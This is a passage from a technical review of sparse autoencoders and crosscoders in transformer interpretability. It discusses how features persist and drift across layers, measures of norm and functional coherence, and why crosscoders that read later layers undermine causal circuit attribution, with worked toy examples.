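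Lindsey and colleagues expected randomness in SAE training to be the main difficulty. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) later found that two SAEs that differed only in their random starting point shared just 42 percent of their latents, and that some of the unmatched latents still had good explanations. So if an SAE at layer 7 has no counterpart for a latent at layer 6, the feature may have disappeared, or the layer 7 SAE may have learned a different set of latents.

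A crosscoder avoids this problem because it does the merging during training, but its latents also vary between runs. Delisle and Tan trained their two-layer crosscoder from three random starting points. On average, 73 percent of a dictionary's latents had a match in another run, but only 2.7 percent did among the 50 latents whose removal most increased the reconstruction error.

They trace this to massive activations, very large values at a few token positions, which can make a single direction account for most of the variance in a layer. Many different sets of latents can reconstruct that direction equally well, and each run finds a different set. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction from both layers before training and added it back afterwards, 93 percent of the top 50 latents had a match. The figure for the whole dictionary hardly changed. Ranking crosscoder latents by their effect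 on the error may therefore select mostly latents that differ from run to run, although removing the direction before training largely prevents this.

### Subtracting what an earlier layer predicts

Another approach keeps separate dictionaries but removes the repeated information before training them. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, begin with an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. If x is the activation vector at one selected layer and y the vector at the next, they fit A and c so that Ax + c predicts y as closely as possible. The SAE for the later layer then learns only the remainder:

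r = y − (Ax + c)

To reconstruct the later layer, they apply the map to the reconstruction of the earlier one and add the SAE's output:

ŷ = Ax̂ + c + r̂

A latent that writes zᵢdᵢ at the earlier layer therefore also contributes zᵢAdᵢ at the later one. In effect, it has a second decoder vector, Adᵢ, like a crosscoder latent. But a crosscoder learns each latent's vector at each layer separately, while here A determines every latent's second vector from its first. A feature needs no new latent at the later layer if the map carries it forward accurately.

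Poduval and colleagues compared these residualized SAEs (ReSAEs) with ordinary ones on four layers of Pythia-1.4B and on sets of four to seven layers of Gemma-2-9B. Every SAE had 65,536 latents, so the method freed latents to represent other things rather than reducing their number. On Pythia, the ReSAEs' decoder vectors were somewhat less similar to one another than those of ordinary SAEs. The difference was largest with 80 active latents per layer, where the average similarity of a decoder vector to its closest neighbour was 0.189 for ReSAEs and 0.222 for ordinary SAEs.

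The ReSAEs explained 78 to 86 percent of the variance in Pythia's activations, depending on sparsity, while ordinary SAEs explained 82 to 90 percent. Yet ReSAEs often preserved the model's predictions better. Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at all selected layers with reconstructions and measured the increase in cross-entropy, the model's error in predicting the next token. In Gemma, with 160 active latents per layer and each replacement affecting the layers after it, cross-entropy rose by 0.74 to 1.09 with ReSAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs. In Pythia, the increase was smaller with ReSAEs when 160 or 320 latents were active, but larger when very few were.

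The comparison is not quite even, because ReSAEs and ordinary SAEs use the same number of active latents over the whole model but not for each layer. At the fourth selected layer, a ReSAE reconstruction combines the active latents of all four dictionaries, while an ordinary SAE uses only its own.

ReSAEs also usually scored lower than ordinary SAEs in an intervention test on Pythia, which removes latents for an irrelevant attribute and checks whether the relevant information survives. With 160 active latents and removals at every layer, the SAEs scored −0.01 and the ReSAEs −0.12. Poduval and colleagues suggest that removing latents from several ReSAEs at once can also remove useful information. They did not compare ReSAEs with crosscoders, so their experiments don't show whether learning a separate decoder vector for every latent and layer is worth the much greater training compute.

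## What it means for a feature to persist across layers

A shared dictionary reduces the number of latents needed only if features at different layers are in some sense the same. Researchers have used at least three tests of sameness: whether a feature has the same direction at both layers, whether it is active on the same inputs, and whether a single latent draws on both layers for its activation. These tests can give different results, so findings about how many layers a feature persists for depend heavily on which test a method uses.

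### Direction, inputs and dependence

The dictionary that Yun and colleagues fitted to BERT and the multi-layer SAE both identify a feature across layers by its direction. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with crosscoders, which treat a feature as the same if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction changes. They call such a change feature drift. Demou and colleagues add a test of dependence, which measures how many layers are needed to compute a latent's activation.

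For example, suppose that each layer's activation vector has only two numbers. When a text mentions a dog, the vector is (1, 0) at layer 5 and (0, 1) at layer 6. The feature changes direction between the layers but is active on the same texts. A crosscoder can represent it with one latent that has decoder vector (1, 0) at layer 5 and (0, 1) at layer 6. The encoder can read the whole signal from layer 5, or half from each layer. The latent's activation is 1 either way, so the reconstructions are identical. But if we replace the layer 6 vector with zeros, the activation stays at 1 in the first case and falls to ½ in the second.

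A direction can also change its meaning between layers. If layer 6 deletes the dog signal and uses (1, 0) for legal contracts instead, different inputs activate the same direction at the two layers.

| Situation | Same direction | Same inputs | Latent depends on both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog feature changes direction, encoder reads layer 5 only | no | yes | no |
| Dog feature changes direction, encoder reads half from each layer | no | yes | yes |
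| One direction stands for dogs at layer 5 and contracts at layer 6 | yes | no | – |

The first two rows describe the same model. Direction and inputs concern how the model represents a feature, while dependence concerns the encoder trained to detect it.

Researchers can also test for persistence with separate SAEs by comparing latents' activations on the same inputs. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* counted a latent in GPT-2 Small as passed through if its activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of a latent in the next layer. One chain of latents for panic and alarm ran from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. Such chains were common, but more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80 percent did in the later layers.

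Some of these latents may have disappeared only because the next SAE failed to learn the feature. To check this, the researchers looked for the missing features in the next SAE's reconstruction error and found no sign of them. But they looked along each feature's old direction, so they could have missed a feature that was still present in a new direction.

Direction is also an unreliable guide to which features influence which. Droste, Adriano and colleagues trained SAEs on the stream before and after one layer of Pythia-160M, and on that layer's MLP output (*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, 2026). They looked for cases where a latent in the earlier stream and a latent in the MLP output together predicted a latent in the later stream. They then removed the MLP latent's contribution and measured the effect on the later latent.

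In 38,125 cases, the effect was strong, meaning that the later latent changed by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88 percent of these, neither of the two earlier latents had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the later one. Strong effects were still more common when the MLP latent and the later latent had a similarity of at least 0.7, occurring in 70 percent of those cases compared with 14.5 percent overall. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, the share of strong effects without a close match was lower, at 53.6 percent. Droste and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the results concern one feature helping to produce another rather than one feature persisting. Still, an analyst who connected layers only by matching directions would have missed most of the strong effects in Pythia.

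### Profiles and drift

Lindsey and colleagues examined both persistence and drift in their 18-layer crosscoder. They plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen latents across the layers, scaling each profile to a maximum of 1. Most latents' norms peaked at a particular layer and declined in both directions. For some the decline was sudden, which suggests a local feature. More often it was gradual, and many latents had substantial norms at most or even all layers.

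A gradual rise fits the hypothesis of cross-layer superposition, in which several layers jointly build a feature. But Lindsey and colleagues point out that one layer could also produce the whole feature and the next could amplify it. They think circuit analysis would be the best way to tell these cases apart.

Averaging over tokens is another possible cause. Suppose a feature appears suddenly at layer 3 on half of the texts where it occurs, and just as suddenly at layer 8 on the other half. A crosscoder latent that covers both cases has one decoder norm w for each layer. Between layers 3 and 7, the true strength is 1 on half of the texts and 0 on the rest, so the error is

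½(1 − w)² + ½w²

which is smallest at w = ½. The profile then rises in two steps, although the feature never forms gradually on any text. With many different starting layers, the profile would look like a smooth slope.

The directions varied more than the norms. Lindsey and colleagues show one latent whose direction changed at about the same rate as its norm declined, one whose direction stayed fairly stable wherever the latent was strong, and one that persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. In a random sample of 36 latents, most directions were much more stable than expected by chance, but they drifted substantially even between layers where the latent was strong.

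"More stable than chance" is a weak standard in a high-dimensional space. In Pythia-410M's residual stream, which has 1,024 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03, positive or negative. A similarity of 0.2 would be far above chance, yet the two directions would be 78 degrees apart.

Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the residual stream does not carry these features forward unchanged. Layers only add to the stream, but the sum can still change direction. Suppose a feature starts as a vector of length 1, and three later layers each add another vector of length 1 whenever the feature is present, all at right angles to one another and to the original. The total has length 2, and its cosine similarity to the original is 0.5. A later layer that reads along the original direction still receives the same signal from the feature. Drift in a decoder vector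 therefore does not show that later layers can no longer read the feature along its original direction.

### Before and after an MLP

A smaller experiment by Lindsey and colleagues suggests that MLPs do add to existing features in this way. They trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP and on the output the MLP writes back to it. The crosscoder computed its latents from the stream before the MLP alone but used them to reconstruct both. A transcoder reconstructs only the output, so it doesn't separately identify the features that were already in the stream.

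They then compared each latent's two decoder norms by taking the share that belonged to the MLP output. The shares fell into three clear groups:

- Latents with a share near 0 represent features in the stream that the MLP's output does not contain.
- Latents with a share near 1 represent features that the MLP newly computes.
- Latents in between represent features that are present before the MLP and that it also writes.

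The gaps between the groups may look cleaner than they should, because the summed penalty can reduce a weak decoder vector to zero.

Because the encoder reads only the stream before the MLP, an analyst can use the same attribution formula as for transcoders to calculate which existing features give rise to a new one. Lindsey and colleagues often found that the new feature was more abstract than its inputs. For instance, one new feature responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional", while its strongest inputs each responded to one of these words in specific contexts.

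Lindsey and colleagues took the latents in the middle group, those with a share between 0.3 and 0.7, and compared each one's direction before the MLP with its direction in the MLP's output. The similarity was positive on average, but low and highly variable. They suggest that MLPs relay many features without changing them nonlinearly, but write them along a different axis. The stream after the MLP contains the old vector plus the new one, so the feature's overall direction shifts a little at each such layer. This would explain drift without any change in what the feature means, but it remains a suggestion because they did not measure how much of the drift in the 18-layer crosscoder came from MLPs and how much from attention.

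### One direction for every layer

Persistence means something very different in a multi-layer SAE. Lawson and colleagues treated the activation vector at each layer as a separate training example, so a latent has the same direction at every layer but can have a different activation at each. In most of their experiments, 32 latents were active for each token at each layer.

Although many latents were active at only one layer on any given token, most were active at several over a sample of 10 million tokens. To measure the difference, Lawson and colleagues computed the share of a latent's activation on each token that fell at each layer, then the variance of the layer number weighted by those shares. If a latent is active only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 8 on the rest, this variance is zero on every token but 6.25 when all tokens are pooled.

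On average, a latent's variance on a single token was only about 1 to 10 percent of its pooled variance. That pooled variance was 54 to 88 percent of the variance over all latents. So individual latents were active over much of the model's depth, but usually at only a few layers on any one token.

The shared direction explains at least part of this. If a feature's direction drifts, the encoder vector that detected it at layer 5 picks up less of it at layer 6. The latent may then fall out of the top 32 and be replaced by one whose direction fits better. The feature is still in the stream, but the multi-layer SAE represents it with a sequence of latents, each active at only a few layers.

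Lawson and colleagues' comparison of a multi-layer SAE with ordinary SAEs shows how much can change between neighbouring layers. An ordinary SAE trained on layer 2 of Pythia-70M left 10 percent of the variance unexplained at that layer, but 43 percent at layer 1 and 44 percent at layer 3. The multi-layer SAE left 12 percent unexplained at layer 2, so it had learned latents that suited each layer.

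They also checked whether the multi-layer SAE had learned several versions of the same latent for use at different layers, which they expected would produce many pairs of latents with similar decoder vectors. They found far fewer such pairs than in an artificial dictionary containing noisy copies of each vector, so near-identical copies are unlikely. However, if a feature's direction changed a lot across layers, its versions would have quite different decoder vectors, and this check would miss them.

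A more direct test of drift used the tuned lens, a learned transformation that makes each layer's activations more like the final layer's. If latents failed to persist only because the stream's encoding changes between layers, the transformation should have kept them active across many more layers. On individual prompts, the number of layers increased only modestly, and with all tokens pooled, latents became less spread out over the layers.

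This suggests that drift is not the whole explanation, though it may still be a large part of it. The tuned lens learns to match the model's final predictions, so it may not align features that have little effect on the next token.

What a token position represents may also change between layers. Lawson and colleagues note that early layers are likely to encode mainly the token itself and its position, while later layers may encode more complex properties of the surrounding text. Their original design joined the vectors of all layers end to end, as a crosscoder does. They gave it up because they doubted that it made sense to describe such different information with one set of activations, and because they wanted to plot how a latent's activation changes from layer to layer.

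The results of the two methods therefore conflict less than they seem to. A crosscoder latent can't show at which layers a feature appears on a particular token, and a multi-layer SAE latent can't represent a feature whose direction changes across layers.

### Norm coherence and functional coherence

Decoder norms show which layers a latent helps to reconstruct, but not which layers its activation depends on. Demou and colleagues define a separate measure for each. Let Nᵢˡ be the length of latent i's decoder vector at layer l. The latent's norm coherence is

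cᵢⁿ = (Σₗ Nᵢˡ) / (maxₗ Nᵢˡ)

Norm coherence ranges from 1, if the latent writes to a single layer, to the number of layers, if the latent has the same norm at all of them. For example, norms of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 at three layers give a value of 2.

For functional coherence, they replace one layer's activation vector with zeros, leave the others unchanged, and run the encoder again. Let zᵢ(x) be the latent's normal activation and zᵢ(Mₗx) its activation without layer l. The average relative change is

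Sᵢˡ = mean of |zᵢ(x) − zᵢ(Mₗx)| / (zᵢ(x) + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Functional coherence then has the same form as norm coherence:

cᵢᶠ = (Σₗ Sᵢˡ) / (maxₗ Sᵢˡ)

In the dog example, the latent that reads only layer 5 has changes of 1 and 0, so its functional coherence is 1. The latent that reads half from each layer has changes of ½ and ½, so its functional coherence is 2. Both have decoder norms of 1 at each layer, so both have a norm coherence of 2.

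Demou and colleagues' standard crosscoder for eight layers of Pythia-410M had an average norm coherence above 7 and an average functional coherence of about 2.

The high norm coherence is consistent with the peaked profiles that Lindsey and colleagues found. Eight neighbouring layers are a third of Pythia-410M's depth, so a profile that rises and falls over the whole model can look nearly flat across those eight. Demou and colleagues also trained without a sparsity penalty that shrinks weak decoder vectors.

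Functional coherence is a ratio, not a count of layers, so a value of 2 does not necessarily mean that the feature depends on only two layers. The value is also 2 if removing one layer changes the activation by 100 percent and removing each of the other seven changes it by about 14 percent.

Replacing a layer's activations with zeros also removes their average, which normally adds a constant to the encoder's sum. A latent's activation can therefore change even if the layer carries no information about the feature. Replacing the activations with their average instead would avoid this problem.

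### Factorised and masked crosscoders

Demou and colleagues attribute low functional coherence to two properties of the standard crosscoder. First, neither its parameters nor its loss connects what a latent represents at one layer to what it represents at another. Second, the loss does not discourage a latent from depending on a single layer. Their factorized masked crosscoder (fmxcoder) uses shared factors to address the first and the layer masking described earlier to address the second.

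In a standard crosscoder, every encoder weight is a separate number. An fmxcoder calculates the weight for dimension j of the stream, latent i and layer l from three small matrices:

Eⱼᵢₗ = trace(Aⱼ Bᵢ Cₗ)

The trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of the product. Each dimension of the stream has its own matrix Aⱼ, each latent its own Bᵢ, and each layer its own Cₗ. All latents share the matrices for dimensions and layers. The decoder has the same structure. Changing one layer's Cₗ during training affects every latent, and changing Bᵢ affects that latent at every layer.

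Demou and colleagues call this a low-rank factorisation, but the restriction is mild in their main experiments because they chose matrix sizes that kept the total number of parameters about the same. For Gemma 2 2B, Bᵢ has 545 × 32 = 17,440 numbers, compared with 2,304 × 8 = 18,432 encoder weights for a standard latent. The factorisation therefore probably matters mainly because it makes the layers learn together, rather than because it limits what a latent can represent. Consistent with this, functional coherence without masking stayed between about 1.5 and 2.1 even when they cut the number of parameters to an eighth.

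Factorisation alone did not make latents depend on more layers. Demou and colleagues explain that the shared factors allow a latent to extend to layers it does not already use, but masking is what pushes it to do so, so the increase required both factorisation and masking.

They tested how useful the latents were by finding, for each category in six classification tasks, the single latent that best identified texts in that category. The score is F1, which combines how many of the latent's detections are correct with how many of the relevant texts it detects. The averages, out of 100, were:

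| Model | Per-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorised only | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder did much worse than the SAEs on three models and slightly better on GPT-2 Small. Both versions with shared factors beat both baselines on every model. They also reduced the standard crosscoder's squared error by about 25 to 50 percent. On Gemma, the error fell from 3.29 to 2.03 without masking and 2.07 with masking. The SAEs reached 1.58, but they had many more active latents in total.

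The share of variance explained is less informative when one direction dominates the activations. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounts for 96.4 percent of the variance at a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B. Demou and colleagues' standard crosscoder left only 3.1 percent of the variance unexplained on that model. If the dominant direction has the same share in Demou and colleagues' data and the crosscoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, that 3.1 percent is about 86 percent of the variance outside that direction. By the same estimate, the masked fmxcoder would leave about 63 percent of that variance unexplained. These estimates are rough because Delisle and Tan did not test these crosscoders.

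Demou and colleagues also argue that functionally coherent latents represent more meaningful concepts. In a masked fmxcoder for Gemma, latents with a functional coherence of about 7 responded to US states and cities, verbs of advocacy, or words for supernatural beings. Latents with a value of 1 responded to digits, closing brackets, or fragments of words. Norm coherence was between 5.5 and 7.4 for all these examples, so it did not separate the two groups.

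Demou and colleagues then asked GPT-4o-mini to classify latents based on the tokens that activated them most. It classified 405 latents as clearly semantic in the standard Gemma crosscoder and 3,319 in the masked fmxcoder. On the other three models, the standard crosscoders had between 128 and 399 such latents, while the masked fmxcoders had between 1,195 and 2,045. The masked fmxcoders also had more latents for surface patterns on every model except Gemma. The researchers caution that a cheap judge like GPT-4o-mini does not always reliably distinguish shared meaning from a shared grammatical role.

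But the comparison does not show that higher functional coherence produced the semantic latents. The judge compared standard crosscoders with fmxcoders that used both changes, so the shared factors alone may account for much of the increase. The classification scores also suggest this, because the factorised crosscoders without masking scored highest on every model, although their functional coherence on Pythia-410M was no higher than the standard crosscoder's. Adding masking lowered the scores by 5 to 9 points.

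### Does reading few layers mean that a feature is short-lived?

Features can last for more than two layers even when functional coherence is 2. An encoder can often detect a feature present at all eight layers from just one of them, and the loss does not reward it for reading the other seven. The digit latents in Demou and colleagues' examples probably work this way. A token that is a digit at layer 9 is still a digit at layer 16, and the latent had a norm coherence of 5.8, but one layer was enough to detect the digit.

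When a feature persists in a residual stream that changes slowly, an encoder gains little from reading many layers. Averaging several noisy signals can reduce interference from other features, but neighbouring layers hold nearly the same residual stream, so they share much of the interference, and averaging does not remove the shared part.

The masking results also suggest that features persist more than the standard encoder's behaviour implies. Demou and colleagues changed only the crosscoder, not the language model, yet latents came to depend on more layers while the reconstruction error hardly changed. If those extra layers contribute information about the feature, that information must have been there before masking. Whether they do is somewhat uncertain, both because of the effect of removing average activations and because masking trains the crosscoder on the same kind of damage that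 functional coherence uses as a test.

High norm coherence does not prove persistence either. A latent's decoder vectors may represent one feature at some layers and a different feature that tends to occur on the same tokens at others. For example, if texts about courts nearly always lead a model to represent formal language at later layers, one latent may represent courts at earlier layers and formal language at later ones.

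A more direct test would be to fit a separate predictor of a latent's activation at each layer and evaluate it on held-out tokens. If the predictors for layers 9 and 16 both work well, both layers contain the information, whichever layer the crosscoder's encoder reads. Even then, the model might not use the feature at both layers.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, build a related kind of prediction into training. They keep a separate dictionary for each layer and train its latents to predict those of the next layer, so a feature can persist across layers without being the same latent in each. They found closer correspondence between neighbouring layers than with other methods, but caution that their training objective partly overlaps with the measures of correspondence. They therefore rely more on changing latents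 and observing the effect on the model's output.

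## Why reading later layers breaks causal attribution

A latent that follows one feature through many layers could replace several duplicate nodes in a circuit. But a circuit also needs causal edges, which an acausal crosscoder cannot provide by itself, because each latent's activation depends partly on layers that the model computes after the ones the latent is supposed to explain.

### An edge needs an order

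If one latent drives another, changing the first changes the second, but not vice versa. In a transformer, this asymmetry comes from the order of computation, since nothing at layer 6 can alter layer 5 once the model has computed it. The source of an edge must therefore have its value before the target does.

The attribution formula of Dunefsky and colleagues, zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ), assumes that latent j is at a later layer than latent i, and Shi and colleagues state it only for that case. They add that even then the formula does not show that i makes j fire, because it assumes that j is already active and ignores j's threshold.

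An example from Lindsey and colleagues shows why the order matters for latents that span several layers. Latent i reads layer 10, while latent j reads layer 1 and writes to all later layers. If i's activity depends strongly on what j writes at layer 10, an analyst can "hop back" and attribute that influence to j's activity at layer 1, without tracing it through a separate copy of the feature at every layer in between.

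This works because j already had its value at layer 1. If j also read every later layer, the same hop would lead to a value that depends on layer 10 and everything after it. Part of that value might even be an effect of the feature that i detects.

### When an acausal latent gets its value

An acausal latent's activation depends on a sum over layers, so it can't be computed until the model has computed the last layer in that sum. Suppose a latent has a bias of −1 and receives 0.8 from layer 1, 0.8 from layer 2 and −0.9 from layer 3. The running total is −0.2 after layer 1, 0.6 after layer 2 and −0.3 after layer 3. The latent is inactive, although it would have been active if the sum had stopped at layer 2.

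The same delay makes it harder to remove a latent from a running model. With an SAE, a researcher can run the model up to the SAE's layer, change the activations there, and continue. *Research sprint single model crosscoder feature ablation* (2025) tried removing latents with an acausal crosscoder on a small story-writing model. This required running each token through the entire model to find out which latents were active, then going back to an earlier layer, making the change, and running the rest again.

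A crosscoder that covers every layer computes all its latents at once, after the last layer, so none of them comes before any other. Token order does not put them in causal order either. Attention at a later token can read an earlier token's activations only from layers before its own, so it can never read the final layer. Part of an acausal latent's value is therefore computed too late to influence any other token.

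Restricting latents to windows of neighbouring layers is only a limited fix. A latent that covers layers 1 to 6 clearly comes before one that covers layers 7 to 12, but the attribution formula gives no edge between them because there is no layer where one writes and the other reads. The formula gives edges only between latents whose windows overlap, and those latents have no clear order.

### Attribution without an order

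An analyst could still apply the formula to an acausal crosscoder by adding up the overlaps at all layers:

contribution of i to j = zᵢ Σₗ (dᵢˡ · eⱼˡ)

In an acausal crosscoder, every latent can be a source for every other latent and for itself, whereas with one transcoder per layer, only latents from earlier layers appear as sources.

The formula now includes a latent's contribution to its own activation. Suppose latent j is the only active latent, all biases and offsets are zero, and the reconstruction is exact. The stream at layer l is then zⱼdⱼˡ. The encoder turns this back into zⱼ Σₗ (dⱼˡ · eⱼˡ), which must equal zⱼ, so the overlaps must sum to 1. The formula therefore attributes the latent's entire activation to the latent itself. This would be true for any network that the crosscoder reconstructs well. It shows that the encoder and decoder fit together, but not how the model computed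 the feature.

### A toy model with two features

The following model is invented for illustration and small enough to check by hand. Its residual stream has two numbers. The first holds a feature A, which is either 0 or 2 at layer 1. An MLP then writes a second feature, B = ReLU(A − 1), into the stream at layer 2. Layer 3 is a copy of layer 2.

| | When A is 0 | When A is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
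| Layer 2 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Layer 3 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

A causes B, and B has no effect on A. A correct circuit has one edge, from A to B.

Suppose first that a crosscoder has a separate latent for each feature. Latent a has activation 2 when A is present and writes (1, 0) at all three layers. Latent b has activation 1 and writes (0, 1) at layers 2 and 3. Many different encoders produce these activations, and the formula gives a different graph for each:

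| What the latents read | Share of b attributed to a | Share of a attributed to b |
|---|---|---|
| Both read A at layer 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Both read a mixture of A at layer 1 and B at layer 3 | 50% | 50% |
| a reads A at layer 3, and b reads B at layer 3 | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, a gives weight ½ to A at layer 1 and weight 1 to B at layer 3, and b gives each of them half the weight that a does. The formula produces edges in both directions, even though B never influences A in the model. In the third row, the formula attributes each latent's activation entirely to the latent itself.

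Only the first row matches the model. All three crosscoders have identical activations and decoder vectors, so they have the same loss, and training does not favour the encoder that gives the correct graph.

A single latent can do even better. Let it read B at layer 3, so that its activation is 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise. It writes (2, 0) at layer 1 and (2, 1) at layers 2 and 3, which reconstructs every layer exactly. The penalty uses the sum of decoder norms:

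- Separate latents have a total of 2 × 3 for a and 1 × 2 for b, which is 8.
- The single latent has 2 + √5 + √5, which is about 6.47.

The L2 norm of the norms is also lower for the single latent (3.74, against 4.88 for two latents), and under a TopK rule the single latent takes up one place instead of two.

The edge from A to B is gone because there is no second latent for it to connect to. The crosscoder also gives the wrong result under an intervention. If we erase B at layer 3, the latent's activation falls to 0, and the reconstruction of layer 1 changes from (2, 0) to (0, 0). But layer 1 of the model still contains A, because the model computed that layer before the intervention.

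### Information from the future and merged causes

The single latent has two separate faults. It describes layer 1 using information from layer 3, which the model computes later. It also merges a cause with its effect, which hides the MLP's computation of B from A inside one node.

Either fault can occur without the other. In the last row of the table above, A and B have separate latents, but both read layer 3. The edge is missing because b reads B after the MLP has computed it from A, instead of reading A itself. Conversely, the single latent could read A at layer 1 with weight ½. Its activation and penalty would stay the same, and erasing B at layer 3 would no longer affect it, but it would still merge A with B. A ban on reading later layers therefore does not necessarily prevent merging. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* reports that dictionaries that cannot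 read later layers similarly represented multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits.

The merger may look like an artifact of the toy model, in which A never occurs without B. So suppose that A can also be 1, which is too weak to produce B. The crosscoder now needs two latents in any case. It could use one for A and one for B, as before. Or it could keep the merged latent, which reads B at layer 3, and add a latent that reads A − 2B at layer 3. The added latent has activation 1 when A is 1, and 0 when A is 0 or 2. Both arrangements reconstruct every layer exactly, with these penalties:

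| Value of A | Separate latents for A and B | Merged latent plus "A without B" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.47 |

The merged arrangement still has a lower training loss. Its second latent looks like a detector for A, but it switches off exactly when A is strong enough to have an effect.

Barez and colleagues describe a similar failure in SAEs, which they call feature absorption. A latent for words that start with S may not fire on "short" because a more specific latent for that word fires instead, having absorbed part of the general latent's direction. In the toy model, the latent for B absorbs the direction of B's own cause. Reading a later layer makes this possible, because a single ReLU applied to A at layer 1 cannot go from 0 to 1 and back to 0 as A rises from 0 to 2.

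Reading later layers could also distort an analysis of a real model when a feature can arise in more than one way. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* (Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical feature that a single MLP can produce at some layer, but that components in the three layers before it can also build up gradually. Because an acausal latent has the same profile across layers on every token, the crosscoder adds the intermediate steps to the three earlier layers even on a token where the single MLP produced the feature alone. An analyst who traced edges to those steps would be explaining steps that did not happen on that token. The paper raises this as a possibility and does not measure how often it happens.

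### Which layers an encoder may read

Researchers who want to use crosscoders for circuit analysis therefore restrict the encoder. In *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use weakly causal crosscoders, in which each latent reads one layer. They explain that this stops latents from using information from later layers to encode earlier activations. Lindsey and colleagues' condition for simpler circuits has the same effect, since it also requires each encoder to read a single layer.

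Barez and colleagues' looser definition of a causal crosscoder still allows latents to be ordered. A latent that reads layers 1 to 5 can be computed at layer 5, and it can reconstruct layer 5 and later layers without using information from any layer after 5. Ordering doesn't require each latent to read only one layer, but that restriction makes attribution simpler because each pair of latents then has only one dot product to interpret.

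Barez and colleagues also say that crosscoders in general simplify circuits, because features can "jump" across operations that leave them unchanged. But the crosscoder they define there reads every layer. As the toy model shows, a latent in such a crosscoder can jump across a computation as easily as across a copy, and its activation doesn't show which it skipped.

### Do later layers contain anything new?

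One objection is that reading later layers is harmless because a transformer is deterministic. On this view, the activations at layer 1 determine those at layer 3, so an earlier latent could have computed anything that a latent gets from reading layer 3.

This is true of the toy model, where B follows from A. But the circuit is supposed to explain how the model works out B from A, and a latent that reads B directly skips that step by using the model's answer.

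In a real transformer, the objection also fails for a single token position, because attention brings in information from other positions. In "The dog barked because it was hungry", the residual stream at "it" initially contains little more than the word and its position. A later layer may add that "it" refers to the dog. Suppose an acausal latent activates when "it" refers to a dog. If that latent has a decoder vector at the first layer, its reconstruction of that layer depends on information that was not yet available at that position.

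### Assigning each latent to a layer afterwards

Another possible workaround is to train an acausal crosscoder and then assign each latent to the layer where its decoder norm is largest. Most latents in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder peak at a particular layer, so this roughly orders features by where they are strongest. If two latents are far apart and each is confined to a few neighbouring layers, the assignment may also indicate which came first.

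However, assigning a latent to a layer doesn't change which layers its activation depends on. In the toy model, the merged latent has decoder norms of 2, 2.24 and 2.24, so we would assign it to layer 2 or layer 3. Its reconstruction of layer 1 would still fail if we erased B at layer 3. We could restrict the encoder to the assigned layer, but this latent reads nothing at layer 2, so it would never activate if assigned there. We would have to retrain with that restriction, which would give us a causal crosscoder.

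Decoder norms also don't show which layers a latent reads. An analyst could instead find the layer that contributes most to the latent's activation. This would work for a latent that reads mainly one layer and writes almost nothing to earlier layers, making it close to weakly causal. But few latents may meet this condition, since the average latent in Demou and colleagues' standard crosscoder for Pythia-410M wrote to nearly all eight layers despite its low functional coherence. A latent that reads mainly the fifth layer and writes to all eight still reconstructs the first four layers from a later one.

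### Finding the activations again, layer by layer

Kutsyk and colleagues proposed keeping the trained decoder vectors but dropping the encoder. Their method, gradient pursuit, searches for a small set of latents whose decoder vectors at a given layer add up to the activation vector there. Running this search separately at each layer gives each latent a separate activation per layer, none of which depends on later layers.

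This removes information from later layers, but it does not undo a merger. In the toy model, the merged latent would have activation 1 at layer 1 whatever happened at layer 3. It would also have activation 1 at layers 2 and 3, so it would look like one feature that persists, although the MLP has computed B in between. The graph would again need a node for every layer where a latent is active, losing the reduction in nodes that made shared latents attractive for circuits. Finding edges would also require another method, since attribution by dot products relies on the encoder vectors. Kutsyk and colleagues did not test the method, because many latents in their crosscoders never activated and the reconstruction loss stayed higher than they wanted.

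### Using latents as labels

The most modest option is to give up causal claims and treat an acausal latent as a label for activity that occurs together at different layers. Barez and colleagues recommend acausal crosscoders for this use, which they describe as understanding "post-hoc feature relationships" across the full model. *Replication crosscoder based stage wise model diffing* also uses acausal crosscoders over all layers, partly to study cross-layer features throughout a model.

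Even the merged latent in the toy model is correct as a label. It is active exactly when the stream contains A at layer 1 and both A and B at layers 2 and 3. That is enough for the results on redundancy and drift, which concern which directions occur together and how they change with depth.

Labels can also support some statements about computation that do not require one latent to come before another. *Interactions between crosscoder features* measures how strongly active latents drive the same MLP neuron. At each neuron, it counts the input from every active latent except the most influential one as interaction. Two latents can therefore interact without either causing the other. According to the paper, crosscoders without circuits will probably also leave much of a model's behaviour unexplained.

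A latent's label does not show what causes it or what it causes. If two latents are usually active together, one may cause the other, or both may result from something earlier. To find out, a researcher has to change the model's activations at a chosen layer and observe what happens afterwards. Any causal link found this way starts from a latent's direction at that layer, and it may not hold for the same latent's direction at another layer.

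## What acausal crosscoders can still show about computation

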